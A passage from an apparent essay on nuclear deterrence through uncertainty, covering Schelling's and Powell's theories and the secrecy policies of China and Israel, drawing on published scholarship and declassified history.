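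If a state threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war and fails to stop its opponent, the odds are still nineteen to one that it will escape war. It also doesn't lose credibility as a caught bluffer would. Schelling pointed out that someone who survives one round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe. That is true if the player knows how many bullets are in the gun, but an opponent unsure of the risk can learn from uneventful crises. If it began by thinking the risk equally likely to be 5 per cent or zero, one such crisis would barely change its mind, but after twenty it would put the chance that the risk is 5 per cent at only about 26 per cent.

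Making an opponent undo an action is harder than deterring one, because the opponent can simply wait. Schelling suggested creating a risk of war and letting it continue until the opponent complies. He imagined a box with a roulette wheel that would spin once a day, start a total war if it hit a certain combination, and stop only when the Soviet Union had met the demands. In another example, he put the risk at 1 per cent a week. That adds up to about 10 per cent over ten weeks and 41 per cent over a year, so this kind of threat suits demands that the other side can meet quickly.

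### Powell's contests of resolve

Both climbers can step down the slope, and Schelling's image does not settle which of them will give in. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats a crisis as a contest in which the risk of disaster keeps rising until one side finds it too high. He defines a state's *resolve*, $R$, as the largest risk of suffering a nuclear strike that it would accept in order to prevail. If $w$ is the value of prevailing, $s$ the cost of giving in and $d$ the cost of disaster, the state is indifferent when $w(1-R)-dR=-s$, which gives

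$$R=\frac{w+s}{w+d}.$$

A state that would gain 40 by prevailing, lose 10 by giving in and lose 1,000 in a disaster has a resolve of 4.8 per cent. If it would lose 160 by giving in, perhaps because the government would fall, its resolve rises to 19 per cent.

Powell compares the contest to an unusual auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side willing to bid more wins, but both sides run the risk set by the lower bid, because the risk stops rising when the first side drops out. If both know which of them has more resolve, the less resolute side does not bid and there is no crisis. Crises happen when each has reason to think it may be the more resolute. Even then, the risk may stay well below what either would tolerate. In one of Powell's calculations, each side thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 per cent or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10 per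 cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

Some critics took the theory to predict that leaders would be eager to run risks, and pointed out that leaders in real crises have been very cautious. Powell replies that a leader can hate every increase in risk and still hate giving in more. He cites Marc Trachtenberg's findings on the Cuban missile crisis. Leading officials believed that nuclear war could start without anyone making a calculated decision to start it. They accepted some risk of this and deliberately used it to influence Soviet choices.

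Powell expects a small nuclear state to have more resolve than the United States when the survival of the small state's government is at stake, because the United States would have less to lose by leaving it alone. A state with few weapons can therefore win a contest of resolve against one with thousands. But it needs some way to do serious harm, since Powell's model applies only if both sides consider some outcome worse than giving in.

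### Losing control and losing weapons

Schelling's threat deters through doubt about whether a crisis will get out of control, while first-strike uncertainty deters through doubt about how much of the defender's force would survive an attack. The risk of losing control rises when governments move troops and put weapons on alert, and falls when one of them backs off. Doubt about what would survive exists even when there is no crisis.

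The two kinds of doubt also require different things of the state that uses them. A state that uses the risk of losing control must share that risk, and its opponent must see it. A state that hides its missiles knows where they are, so only the attacker is in doubt. In a footnote to chapter 7, Schelling described the dilemma of a state that must prove a threat with evidence that helps the enemy defeat it. If it stations troops in a disputed area to show that it would fight there, the enemy learns exactly where they are.

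Schelling wanted escalation to involve chance, but he wanted the weapons' survival to be as certain as possible. He argued in chapter 10 that 200 bombers safe from attack could be worth as much as 2,000 with only a 10 per cent chance of surviving. He valued concealment, especially of missile submarines, because it made survival more certain. He also saw a case for large numbers. Suppose the United States needed 100 missiles left after an attack, and each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying its target. The Soviet Union would need a little over 200 missiles to defeat an American force of 200, more than 800 to defeat 400, and more than 2,400 to defeat 800.

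The two doubts combine after a first strike that destroys almost all of a state's weapons but spares its cities. Leaders who thought calmly might not fire the few weapons left, because the attacker would then destroy the cities. But the leaders might be dead or cut off, and a surviving crew might fire anyway. If the attacker sees a 40 per cent chance that some weapons survive and a 25 per cent chance that someone then fires them, it faces a 10 per cent risk of retaliation. If retaliation would mean a loss of 1,000, the expected loss is 100.

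If crews cannot fire without a code from the capital, destroying the capital may cut the 25 per cent to almost nothing. Letting crews fire on their own authority avoids this, but makes an unauthorised launch more likely at all times.

Powell's formula shows why the risk of escalation does not deter an attacker that is sure none of its opponent's weapons will survive. He used the formula to study missile defence. A defence of effectiveness $e$ reduces the loss in a disaster from $d$ to $(1-e)d$, and so increases the resolve of the state that has it. A first strike that destroys the opponent's weapons before they can fire has the same effect. If the state with a resolve of 4.8 per cent expects such a strike to cut its loss from 1,000 to 100, its resolve rises to 36 per cent. If it expects to lose nothing, it will accept any risk of escalation.

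A vulnerable force has some deterrent effect on a stronger opponent only because its owner might fire it before the attack arrives. Fear of such a launch also tempts the opponent to strike first.

Even a force that is certain to survive does not make up for a lack of escalation risk. If both sides had invulnerable submarines and perfect control over them, either could seize a small territory from the other without much fear of nuclear war. According to Pollack, Schelling later recalled that some analysts had worried that "too much stability" might let the Soviet Union attack Western Europe without an American nuclear response.

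### How much is really left to chance

Schelling's roulette box starts a war without anyone deciding to. The political scientists Pauly and McDermott object in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023) that almost nothing in a real crisis works this way. Unless a government has built a doomsday machine, someone still has to choose to use nuclear weapons, even after an accident or a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission, and there were several false warnings of missile attack. Leaders did not control these events, but they could choose how to respond, and they did not go to war.

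If leaders always chose rationally, an accident would frighten nobody, because no rational leader would start a war of mutual destruction. Robert Powell had similarly argued in earlier work that if the final irrational act is implausible, there is nothing to leave to chance. Pauly and McDermott answer that leaders are not reliably rational. They may overreact to an accident, lose their temper after a humiliation, or misread something the other side's forces did without orders. An opponent cannot be sure how a frightened or angry person will choose, and that doubt makes the threat effective.

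Pauly and McDermott say that Schelling's theory "discounts humans". That fairly describes the roulette box, but it is less fair to the end of chapter 8, where Schelling describes how governments decide. He discusses panic, misuse of authority, how much depends on who happens to be in the room, and the emotional limits of leaders under strain.

Their objection is a bigger problem for the numerical probabilities. If the risk depends on a leader's state of mind, no government can set it at 5 per cent, and its opponent's estimate may be very different from its own. A leader known to be calm can threaten less risk. Opponents who see a leader let an accident pass also learn something about how that leader might react to the next one, whereas one spin of a roulette wheel doesn't help anyone predict the next. The objection matters less for retaliation after a disarming strike, because a leader whose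 country has just suffered a nuclear attack is likely to be angry enough to make the threat believable.

Another difficulty is that the risk of escalation frightens the defender too. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a crisis in which a defender first decides how heavily to arm with conventional weapons. A challenger then decides whether to demand territory, and the defender decides whether to fight for it. Neither would start a nuclear war on purpose, but any fighting might lead to one by accident, and the risk grows the longer the fighting lasts.

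Let $p$ be the defender's chance of winning the conventional war, which it can raise by arming. The defender, $D$, and the challenger, $C$, value the territory at $v_D$ and $v_C$. A year of fighting costs them $c_D$ and $c_C$, and a nuclear exchange would cost them $N_D$ and $N_C$. The yearly risk of nuclear escalation is $n$, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly wars end by conventional means. To deter the challenger, the defender needs

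$$p\ge\frac{\alpha v_C}{c_C+nN_C}\quad\text{and}\quad p\ge1-\frac{\alpha v_D}{c_D+nN_D}.$$

The first condition ensures that war would be too harmful to the challenger to be worth starting, and the second ensures that the defender is willing to fight. A higher nuclear risk makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1, so that a war between equals lasts about three months on average, and that each side loses 10 from a year of fighting and would lose 1,000 in a nuclear exchange. If the territory is worth 16 to the defender and 8 to the challenger, the defender in a world without nuclear weapons needs an 80 per cent chance of winning to deter the challenger. A 1 per cent yearly risk of escalation cuts this to 40 per cent. If the territory is worth 6 to the defender and 2 to the challenger, the same risk *raises* the chance the defender needs from 40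 to 70 per cent, because with a lower chance it would rather give up the territory than fight.

Schram therefore expects nuclear risk to replace some conventional forces where both sides care a great deal, as they did about West Germany, and to increase the need for conventional forces where both care less. In the second case, a state that hopes a nuclear force will save it money on its army may not get those savings. The model covers only disputes that do not threaten either side's existence, and it allows only the defender to arm. Schram notes that letting the challenger arm as well would sometimes undermine the results.

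In the model, both sides also have a reason to keep wars short. In the example above, a war between equals has about one chance in 400 of ending in a nuclear exchange. If one side has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the war is usually over sooner and the risk falls to about one in 1,100. Schram uses this to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so quickly instead of acting with restraint. An earlier model, in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), assumed that adding conventional forces always raises the risk of escalation. *Threading the Needle* (2025) departs further from Schelling, arguing that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent by threatening a limited conventional success while keeping escalation within the limits it wants.

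Schram assumes that a nuclear exchange would be terrible for the challenger, but it might not be if the defender's weapons are few and easy to find. In the example with the more valuable territory, suppose the challenger could destroy most of those weapons first and expected to lose 100 in a nuclear exchange instead of 1,000. The defender would then need a 73 per cent chance of winning the conventional war, up from 40 per cent. If the defender hid its weapons well enough that the challenger again feared losing 1,000, the smaller army would be enough.

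## China's secrecy about the size and location of its arsenal

China tested its first nuclear device in October 1964 and has never published how many nuclear weapons it has. Until recently it had a few hundred at most and kept nearly all of them unready to fire, while the Soviet Union and the United States had many thousands. China's record is the longest test of whether uncertainty about surviving weapons can deter a first strike. It is an imperfect test because China's rivals often had other reasons not to attack.

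China's original nuclear aim was modest. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw the bomb and missile programmes, said their purpose was to give China "the rudimentary means of counter strike" if it suffered a nuclear attack. Wu takes "rudimentary" to mean that Nie expected retaliation to be possible rather than assured. Mao Zedong had said that China might make a few atomic bombs but did not intend to use them, and in 1983 Deng Xiaoping, by then China's most powerful leader, called the weapons symbolic.

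### Hiding the number, the missiles and the warheads

Li Bin, an arms control scholar at Tsinghua University, calls the refusal to publish a number "quantitative ambiguity". In the July 2025 Brookings essay *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, he writes that China had to rely on it after acquiring long-range missiles in the 1980s, because its arsenal was so small that it could hardly survive an attack. In 1981 China deployed the DF-5, its first missile able to reach the continental United States. According to Wu, China still had only four DF-5s in 1992, all liquid-fuelled and based in silos.

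An attacker that knows there are four missiles can stop searching once it has found four. If it does not know the total, it has to wonder about a fifth. Suppose American intelligence had found four silos, believed that it found any given silo nine times in ten, and had started out thinking that totals of four, five and six were equally likely. Finding exactly four is half as likely if there are five silos as if there are four, and 0.15 times as likely if there are six. The chance that at least one silo is still hidden is therefore

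$$\frac{0.5+0.15}{1+0.5+0.15}\approx 0.39.$$

If American intelligence could find 99 silos in 100, the chance would drop to 5 per cent. Li likewise writes that as American detection improved, ambiguity about numbers was no longer enough by itself, and China turned to mobile missiles and submarines.

Outsiders can also estimate the maximum number of warheads China could have, as Wu did in 2013 from estimates of its bomb material. At 4 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium per warhead, stocks of about 1.8 tonnes and 16 tonnes would be enough for 450 to 640 warheads. Assuming that China held half the material in reserve, he arrived at 200 to 300.

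China took more trouble to hide the location of its arsenal than its size. Wu noted that Google Earth showed American and Russian silos but not Chinese ones, though he did not suppose that this stopped American spy satellites from finding them. The routine for mobile missiles, which Wu pieced together from Chinese press reports, somewhat resembles the guerrilla war with modern weapons that Deng spoke of in 1978. In peacetime, crews keep the missiles in underground facilities. If the government receives *strategic warning*, meaning signs that another state is preparing a nuclear attack, they drive the missiles to concealed sites and wait. They move to a launch site only when ordered to fire. If a foreign satellite is about to pass over, a convoy on the road stops and camouflages itself. Alternatively, the crews can stay underground during the attack and then roll the missiles out. In 1995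 China finished the "Great Wall Project", more than ten years of digging underground facilities for this purpose.

The routine has weak points. A launch unit for the DF-21, a solid-fuel missile from the 1980s, includes six vehicles. A liquid-fuelled missile needs more trucks to carry its propellant, which makes its unit easier to spot. Chinese missiles could also fire only from sites that engineers had surveyed in advance, so an attacker that found and destroyed every site would make all the missiles unusable without hitting them.

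China also stores its warheads apart from its missiles. It keeps only a few warheads at the missile bases in peacetime, according to a 2004 textbook of the Second Artillery, as China's missile force was called until 2016. Soldiers practise fitting the rest to missiles at the launch sites. Li Bin has pointed out that China would have had almost no deployed warheads under the counting rules of the US-Russian treaties.

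A state's ability to retaliate depends heavily on warning of an attack. Suppose a state has 25 mobile missiles, each with a 10 per cent chance of surviving if its crew has dispersed and a 1 per cent chance if it has not. The chance that at least one survives is 93 per cent with warning and 22 per cent without. An attacker chooses when to strike and will try to give no warning, though it cannot be sure of hiding its preparations.

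China's leaders accepted this weakness to keep control. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Thinking On Nuclear Weapons*, a higher level of alert might strengthen deterrence but would make an accidental launch more likely, and army leaders have long criticised a "purely military viewpoint" that ignores such risks. Storing warheads apart from missiles may even help deterrence. It prevents crews from launching a nuclear attack at short notice, so a rival has less reason to attack out of fear that China will fire first. China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first has the same effect if rivals believe it.

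### Too little doubt in 1969

Secrecy gave China little protection in its first nuclear crisis. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and by the summer Soviet leaders were considering a nuclear attack. China had two H-6 bombers, built to a Soviet design, and a small number of DF-2 missiles. An H-6 could in theory have reached Moscow on a one-way flight, but Nie had called the aircraft clumsy, slow and vulnerable to radar and missiles. The DF-2 could hit only a few cities in the Russian Far East. It depended on bulky fixed equipment, and crews had to launch it within hours of fuelling it. Nie had recommended making a batch of DF-2s partly because "it can embolden ourselves".

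According to Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, the defence minister, Marshal Andrei Grechko, urged the Politburo to use nuclear weapons without restriction and "once and for all get rid of the Chinese threat". On 18 August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked how the United States would react to an attack on China's nuclear facilities. Later that month, American intelligence saw the Soviet air force in the Far East stop flying, which can mean that an air force is preparing all its aircraft at once.

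Chinese leaders took the threat seriously. Most of them left Beijing, and on 17 October Marshal Lin Biao put all the armed forces on alert, including the Second Artillery. Wu writes that this is the only time China has put its nuclear forces on alert.

Neither the Soviet nor the Chinese government seems to have thought that China's nuclear weapons would prevent an attack. Vitaly Shlykov, who oversaw Soviet military intelligence estimates in the early 1970s, recalled that Moscow did not fear them. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov told Shevchenko in 1970 that a large nuclear attack on China would inevitably mean world war, and that a limited one would lead to endless guerrilla fighting. When the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, met his Soviet counterpart at Beijing airport in September 1969, he promised that China would resist a preventive war "to the end" and did not mention nuclear retaliation. Wu concludes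 that Moscow held back because of China's strategy of "people's war", in which a huge population would wear down an invader. The Soviet question to Washington suggests that Soviet leaders also worried about the American response.

China was as secretive about its numbers in 1969 as it was later, but this secrecy left an attacker with little uncertainty because the weapons an attack might have missed were slow bombers and missiles tied to fixed equipment.

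The Americans also thought China's force was weak. In August 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, told the National Security Council that the United States had no ability to disarm the Soviet Union, "but we do have some against China". A month earlier he had secretly visited Beijing to arrange a visit by Nixon. The American government was seeking better relations with China while believing it could destroy at least some of China's nuclear force, so China's safety from American attack in those years owed little to its weapons.

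### Missiles their owners did not trust

In May 1971 China began to deploy the DF-3, a missile with a range of 2,650 kilometres. It used storable propellant, so it needed no fixed facilities and crews could move it. But they needed at least four hours to prepare it for firing, because they had to stand it upright and then load the fuel and the oxidiser one after the other. China had only about 25 of these missiles in the mid-1970s.

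These were enough to persuade American intelligence analysts, who judged in June 1974 that China's force had "achieved a measure of survivability through concealment, mobility, and hardening" and credited China with "a modest but credible nuclear retaliatory capability against the USSR". Wu knows of no earlier American estimate that did so. He infers that foreign governments will believe in a state's ability to retaliate once it has missiles that can reach them, move and hide, and he calls this threshold surprisingly low. It is less surprising given that, with 25 missiles, each needs only a 2.7 per cent chance of surviving to give an even chance that at least one does.

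There is little evidence of Soviet opinion. Soviet intelligence estimates are not available, so Wu relies on a Russian expert, Colonel Viktor Stefashin, who wrote in 1994 that China's nuclear forces became substantial only in 1974. The best evidence of when doubt began to restrain Moscow is therefore an American opinion. That opinion is even weaker evidence that China deterred the United States, because the DF-3 could reach American bases in the Philippines but no American city.

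China's own leaders did not share the new confidence in their missiles. Zhou warned that the missile force was in danger of becoming an "empty shell". The Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval from 1966 to 1976, had thrown the Second Artillery and the factories that supplied it into chaos. In July 1967 the army appointed General Xiang Shouzhi to command the force, but nobody announced the appointment or told him. Forty-three days later, before he had taken up the post, his opponents denounced him. One factory that made the stabilising platforms that guided the DF-5 produced seven between 1971 and 1977, then five in the first half of 1978.

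The most serious weakness was that the Second Artillery could not fire its missiles without help from technicians in the defence industry or at the test ranges. One unit launched a missile on its own in March 1977, but it was an old type that was about to be retired. The force also could not operate its missiles for about half of each year, after experienced soldiers left the service. It called this the hibernation period, and Soviet planners who knew about it could have timed an attack to take advantage of it. The force solved this problem in the early 1980s by training recruits separately before they joined combat units.

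The force fired four missiles in its first large exercise in September 1983 and went on combat duty in 1984. General Zhang Aiping, who in 1981 had called nuclear weapons one of China's two weak points, said in 1986 that China's weapons were few and poor but that it could strike back. Wu therefore dates Chinese leaders' own confidence to the mid-1980s, about ten years after the American estimate.

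He attributes the gap to foreign analysts' habit of treating every deployed missile as ready to fire. For ten years, China may have gained some protection from missiles it could not count on using. This is close to deterrence through uncertainty, although the missiles did exist and civilian technicians might have helped launch them.

The explanation is plausible, but two other things may have widened the gap. The force grew from about 25 DF-3s to about 110 over the same ten years. With 110 missiles, each needs only a 0.6 per cent chance of surviving for there to be an even chance that at least one survives, so Chinese leaders had reason to feel safer even if their crews had learned nothing. Wu also treats leaders' silence about nuclear retaliation as a sign that they lacked confidence. In 1978, for example, Deng said China did not fear a Soviet invasion because it had a large territory and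 population and long experience of war. But he was talking about invasion, and a government that had promised never to use nuclear weapons first had good reason not to threaten to use them in response.

### How much the secrecy protected China

After examining what leaders believed, Wu used his 2020 paper to model what an attack might have done. Exchange models of this kind assign the attacker's warheads to targets, apply a probability that each target is destroyed, and count what remains. In his simplified version, China's retaliation was not assured in any of the three attacks modeled. The earliest was set in 1984, the year the Second Artillery went on combat duty and China's leaders gained confidence in it, yet the model shows that the force might not have survived.

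Wu (2019), who had worked for six years as a missile engineer in China's aerospace industry, discussed the same model in *Merits of Uncertainty*, a talk at an American weapons laboratory. He stressed that retaliation fell short "according to Western standards" and attributed the result to China's different outlook. That outlook gives weight to the *nuclear taboo*, a widespread feeling that any use of nuclear weapons would be wrong, and puts political control ahead of survivability.

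The outcome of such a model depends mostly on what the attacker knows, and less on how many warheads it has. Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, put the American stockpile at 5,244 warheads and the Chinese one at 500. Halving the American stockpile would still leave more than five warheads for each Chinese one. They conclude that the size of either arsenal has little effect on whether China's weapons survive, and that China has to protect them in other ways, such as hiding some.

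Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who argued in 2006 that the United States could disarm China, started from the same imbalance. Blair and Yali (2006), who criticise this argument, summarise it as a claim that China's arsenal was so small and vulnerable that a decisive American advantage could last a decade or more. Wu also objects to Lieber and Press's argument, but he too found that the Chinese force could well have failed to retaliate. He differs mainly in doubting that a president would order an attack with a good but uncertain chance of success.

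Other scholars describe China's strategy as assured retaliation, including M. Taylor Fravel and Evan Medeiros in *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* (2010) and Cunningham and Fravel in 2015. This is mainly a claim about what China wants. Wu agrees that China has worked hard to make its weapons survive, but he thinks its peacetime habits show that it was content with less than assured retaliation. China could have made retaliation more certain by putting missiles on alert with their warheads attached, but it chose not to.

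Another possibility is that China's secrecy mattered little because nobody had a strong enough motive to attack. The American attitude in 1971 fits this view, as does the 1969 crisis, when Moscow held back from attacking a country it did not expect to retaliate. After 1974, when China's force supposedly passed the threshold, no rival is known to have come as close to a nuclear attack on China. The nearest comparison may be 1979, when China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, and the Soviet Union did not attack China. Soviet leaders may have feared the DF-3s, but the guerrilla war and world war that Ogarkov had predicted in 1970 were still good reasons to stay out.

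China's record is therefore good evidence that a small, hidden force can persuade foreign analysts that it would survive an attack, but much weaker evidence that their belief prevented a war. Li Bin writes that only the United States can say whether China's limited ability to retaliate can deter it, and that American officials have not agreed on an answer.

### The turn to numbers

In 2013 Wu offered China's nuclear force, which was small and kept off alert, as a model for a world with far fewer nuclear weapons. He also dismissed a forecast from the 1990s that China would adopt a more ambitious strategy, because little had changed in sixteen years. The Belfer Center policy brief *Why China Won't Abandon Its Nuclear Strategy of Assured Retaliation* likewise predicted only a modest expansion. In 2021, researchers using commercial satellite images found three large fields of new missile silos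 near Yumen, Hami and Ordos, in China's north and west. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) puts the total at 320 silos.

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 260 in 2015. The Pentagon reported in 2025 that the stockpile was still in the low 600s and that production had slowed, but it still projected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, a date some news reports gave as 2035. The Pentagon has dropped an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China has enough bomb material for roughly 1,000 warheads and would have to produce more to go far beyond that.

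China is now working on all four routes to assured retaliation that Wu once thought unavailable to it. It is building more warheads and expanding its force of mobile intercontinental missiles. At least one of its six Type 094 missile submarines is now reportedly on patrol at all times, though Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged the type noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China’s Nuclear Posture*, thinks China is probably also preparing to launch missiles on warning of an attack.

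A missile cannot leave its silo in time to escape an attack if its warhead is in a depot somewhere else, and Kristensen and colleagues believe that China still stores nearly all its warheads separately. They add that President Xi Jinping has purged so many senior officers, including leaders of the missile force, that he seems unlikely to hand the warheads over in peacetime. The Pentagon expects many of the warheads to be at higher readiness by 2030.

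American missile defence gives China a reason to want more warheads as well as better hiding places. Li and Wu calculate that 64 interceptors, with four fired at each warhead, could engage 16 incoming warheads. If 5 per cent of China's warheads survived an American attack, an arsenal of 240, the number Wu used in 2013, would leave 12, and the defence could engage them all. An arsenal of 620 would leave 31, and the defence would run out of interceptors after engaging 16. China could also have 31 survivors from 240 warheads by raising the survival rate to 13 per cent, but its leaders can be more certain of how many warheads they have built than of how well they have hidden them.

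### What China still will not disclose

In November 2025 China published its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. In the passages that China Daily published, the government repeats its pledge of no first use and claims "the most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of any nuclear-armed state. It also says that it keeps its nuclear capabilities at the minimum level that national security requires, but does not say what that level is. In the text released by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the government complains of an unnamed country that keeps a massive stockpile while strengthening its ability to fight a nuclear war.

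The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* notes that China again refuses to reduce its arsenal, on the grounds that the American and Russian arsenals are far larger. UTS (2025), an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, finds that Beijing's main concern is to be on equal terms with Washington in deterrence, and that arms control is secondary.

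*Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu, 2025) traces this long-standing preference for promises over numbers to China's position as the weaker side. The United States threatened China with nuclear weapons during the Korean War and two crises over Taiwan. In 1963, while China was still developing its bomb, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring it into a treaty limiting tests. When China signed a complete test ban in 1996, it had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050. Chinese officials came to see arms control as a way for stronger states to hold China back, and they prioritized building up their forces and keeping them secret over reassuring other countries.

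Wu argues that China should now change its approach because, as its forces grow, rivals worry more about its intentions and it has more to gain from measures that prevent accidental war. But he does not expect Chinese strategists to accept such measures until they believe their weapons can survive a first strike. He asks the United States to help by limiting its missile defences and accepting that China can retaliate. American strategists are instead discussing how to aim more warheads at the new silos.

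### Whether secrecy failed

Li Bin comes closest to arguing that secrecy stopped working, because better American sensors made it unsafe for China to rely on uncertainty about the number of its weapons. But the remedies he describes, mobile missiles and quieter submarines, are also ways of hiding, so they don't explain the 320 silos visible in satellite photographs.

The timing of the silos is also hard to explain by American technology alone. If Wu's model is right, China's retaliation was already uncertain in 1984, 2000 and 2010, and its leaders accepted that. In his 2019 talk, Wu thought it highly unlikely that the United States could push China's deterrent below its 2010 level, given China's economic and technical strength. A government still satisfied with that level would not have needed the silos, so China's leaders seem to have raised their standard for an adequate deterrent.

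A possible war over Taiwan is one reason China might have expanded its arsenal. In such a war, the United States would have more to gain from destroying China's missiles and more reason to fear that China would fire first, so a chance of retaliation that was enough to deter it in calmer times might no longer be enough. Several of the scholars Cheng surveys connect the buildup with Taiwan. Fiona Cunningham, by contrast, thinks that China still wants to be able to retaliate and to resist nuclear threats, and has changed only how it pursues those goals.

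In Cheng's summary, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Xi has surrounded himself with an increasingly closed circle of loyal officials and that debate about nuclear policy has withered, which has allowed the arsenal to grow quickly. Zhao sees both insecurity and ambition behind the growth. Consistent with this, analysts who compared the 2017 and 2020 editions of a leading Chinese textbook on strategy found that the later one had dropped references to limits on the nuclear force. But textbooks don't determine policy, and Cheng thinks even Chinese officials may not know Xi's reasons.

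Zhao's explanation accounts for the speed of the buildup better than for what China has built. A leader who mainly wanted prestige could have displayed more missiles without paying to make them survivable. The submarines, mobile missiles and probable early-warning system suggest that China also wants to be surer of retaliating.

The view that secrecy was always a second-best policy, which China dropped when it could afford something better, is partly right. Wu wrote in 2013 that China might have liked to be certain of retaliating even though it accepted uncertainty, and China improved the survivability of its missiles whenever it could. But for decades it also built fewer weapons than it had material for and kept them off alert when alerting them would have cost little. Its leaders appear to have thought that a small force, with no certainty of retaliation, was good enough for the dangers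 they faced. On the present evidence, China moved away from relying on secrecy as it grew richer and its leaders demanded more of its forces, and better American detection probably sped up the change.

China remains secretive about its arsenal and has barely acknowledged that the silo fields exist. The superpowers, by contrast, partly replaced secrecy with openness once their forces were secure. China has become a little more willing to display its missiles. In September 2024 it notified the United States and France before test-firing an intercontinental missile, and a year later it showed land-based, submarine-launched and air-launched nuclear missiles together in a parade for the first time.

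No one outside China knows how many of the new silos hold missiles. To match the Pentagon's estimate of the stockpile, Kristensen and colleagues have to assign up to 160 warheads to the silos. If each missile carries one warhead, that might leave half the silos empty. This somewhat resembles the American plan to hide MX missiles among empty shelters, whether or not China intended it. An attacker that cannot tell which silos are full has to aim at all 320, which would take 640 warheads at two per silo. As with the cheaper version of the MX plan, the empty silos would not protect the full ones from an attacker with 640 warheads to spare, but they would use up 320 warheads that it could have aimed elsewhere.

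## Israel's refusal to confirm or deny its weapons

Israel has had nuclear weapons for more than half a century and has never acknowledged them. Its officials' standard answer to questions is that Israel "will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East". According to the Federation of American Scientists, a member of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission told the newspaper Haaretz in 2010 that Israel "neither adds to nor subtracts from this statement". Writers in English usually call the policy nuclear ambiguity. Its Hebrew name, *amimut*, means ambiguity or opacity.

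Avner Cohen, the policy's leading historian, traces the sentence to the mid-1960s, before Israel had a nuclear weapon. Shimon Peres, then deputy defence minister, had said something very like it to President Kennedy in April 1963. In *Israel's NC3 Profile*, a study of who controls the weapons, Cohen (2019) describes a private conference in 1962 at which Israel's leaders argued over the purpose of the nuclear project. Peres wanted to move the army towards nuclear deterrence, while Yigal Allon and Israel Galili wanted to keep it conventional. The prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, refused the project extra money and approved a new armoured brigade instead, but let the nuclear work continue as a kind of national insurance.

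Just before the Six-Day War of June 1967, Israeli technicians improvised two or three nuclear devices. An army colonel, Yitzhak Ya'akov, drew up a plan to fly one by helicopter to an empty part of the eastern Sinai and explode it there if Israel faced destruction. Cohen doubts that anyone could have carried out the plan. But the plan shows that Israeli officers expected to abandon secrecy as a last resort, because the explosion was meant for the enemy to see.

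### The understanding of 1969

In early 1960, American diplomats riding in an Israeli helicopter noticed a large construction site in the Negev desert, according to Egypt Independent's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026). By December the American government had worked out that the site, near the town of Dimona, was for a nuclear programme. Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, arranged yearly American visits to Dimona, but the Israelis hid their work well.

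The meaning of "introduce" became a practical problem in November 1968, when the United States was negotiating to sell Israel F-4 Phantom aircraft. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) reconstructs the dispute from declassified documents and interviews. Paul Warnke, the American negotiator, held that a country introduces nuclear weapons by having them. Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli ambassador, replied that the country also has to test them and declare them publicly. Warnke said years later that this answer made him realise Israel already had the bomb.

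President Nixon took office two months later. In June 1969 a CIA representative told a small group of officials that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads. The officials wanted Israel to promise not to possess nuclear weapons and to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five states give up the right to acquire them. Some wanted to hold back the Phantoms until it did. Nixon was reluctant to withhold the aircraft, so the two officials who questioned Rabin in July had no leverage, and he avoided answering.

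Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, met alone on 26 September 1969. No written record is available, according to the National Security Archive (2006), so historians have had to infer what they agreed from what officials wrote and did afterwards. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, recorded that Nixon's main concern was that Israel should "make no visible introduction of nuclear weapons" and not conduct tests. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted that Israel already had nuclear capability.

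In October Rabin gave Kissinger the answers he had withheld in July. Israel would "not become a nuclear power", would not deploy strategic missiles before 1972, and would leave the decision on the treaty to its next government. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons, and Rabin said only that Israel preferred its own wording. The following February he told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign the treaty. The White House then ended the visits to Dimona.

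Under this bargain, the United States tolerated the weapons as long as Israel neither tested nor declared them. The bargain also gave Washington a reason to keep quiet about what it knew. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that Israel had the bomb, although American intelligence was convinced that it did. Officials feared that if such a statement leaked, it "would have the effect of fact" and cause serious trouble in the Middle East.

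According to Cohen, a committee of senior Israeli officials decided that the promise meant keeping the weapons unassembled. Civilians held the nuclear cores, and the armed forces held the aircraft and missiles. Israel could then say, in a strictly literal sense, that it had the means to make weapons but no weapons, although readying one would probably have taken hours. China also stores warheads apart from missiles, but mainly to keep political control and prevent accidents, whereas for Israel the separation also helped to keep a diplomatic promise.

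### How Israel's silence differs from China's

| | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the weapons | Acknowledges them and tested openly | Neither confirms nor denies them |
| Number | Publishes none | Publishes none |
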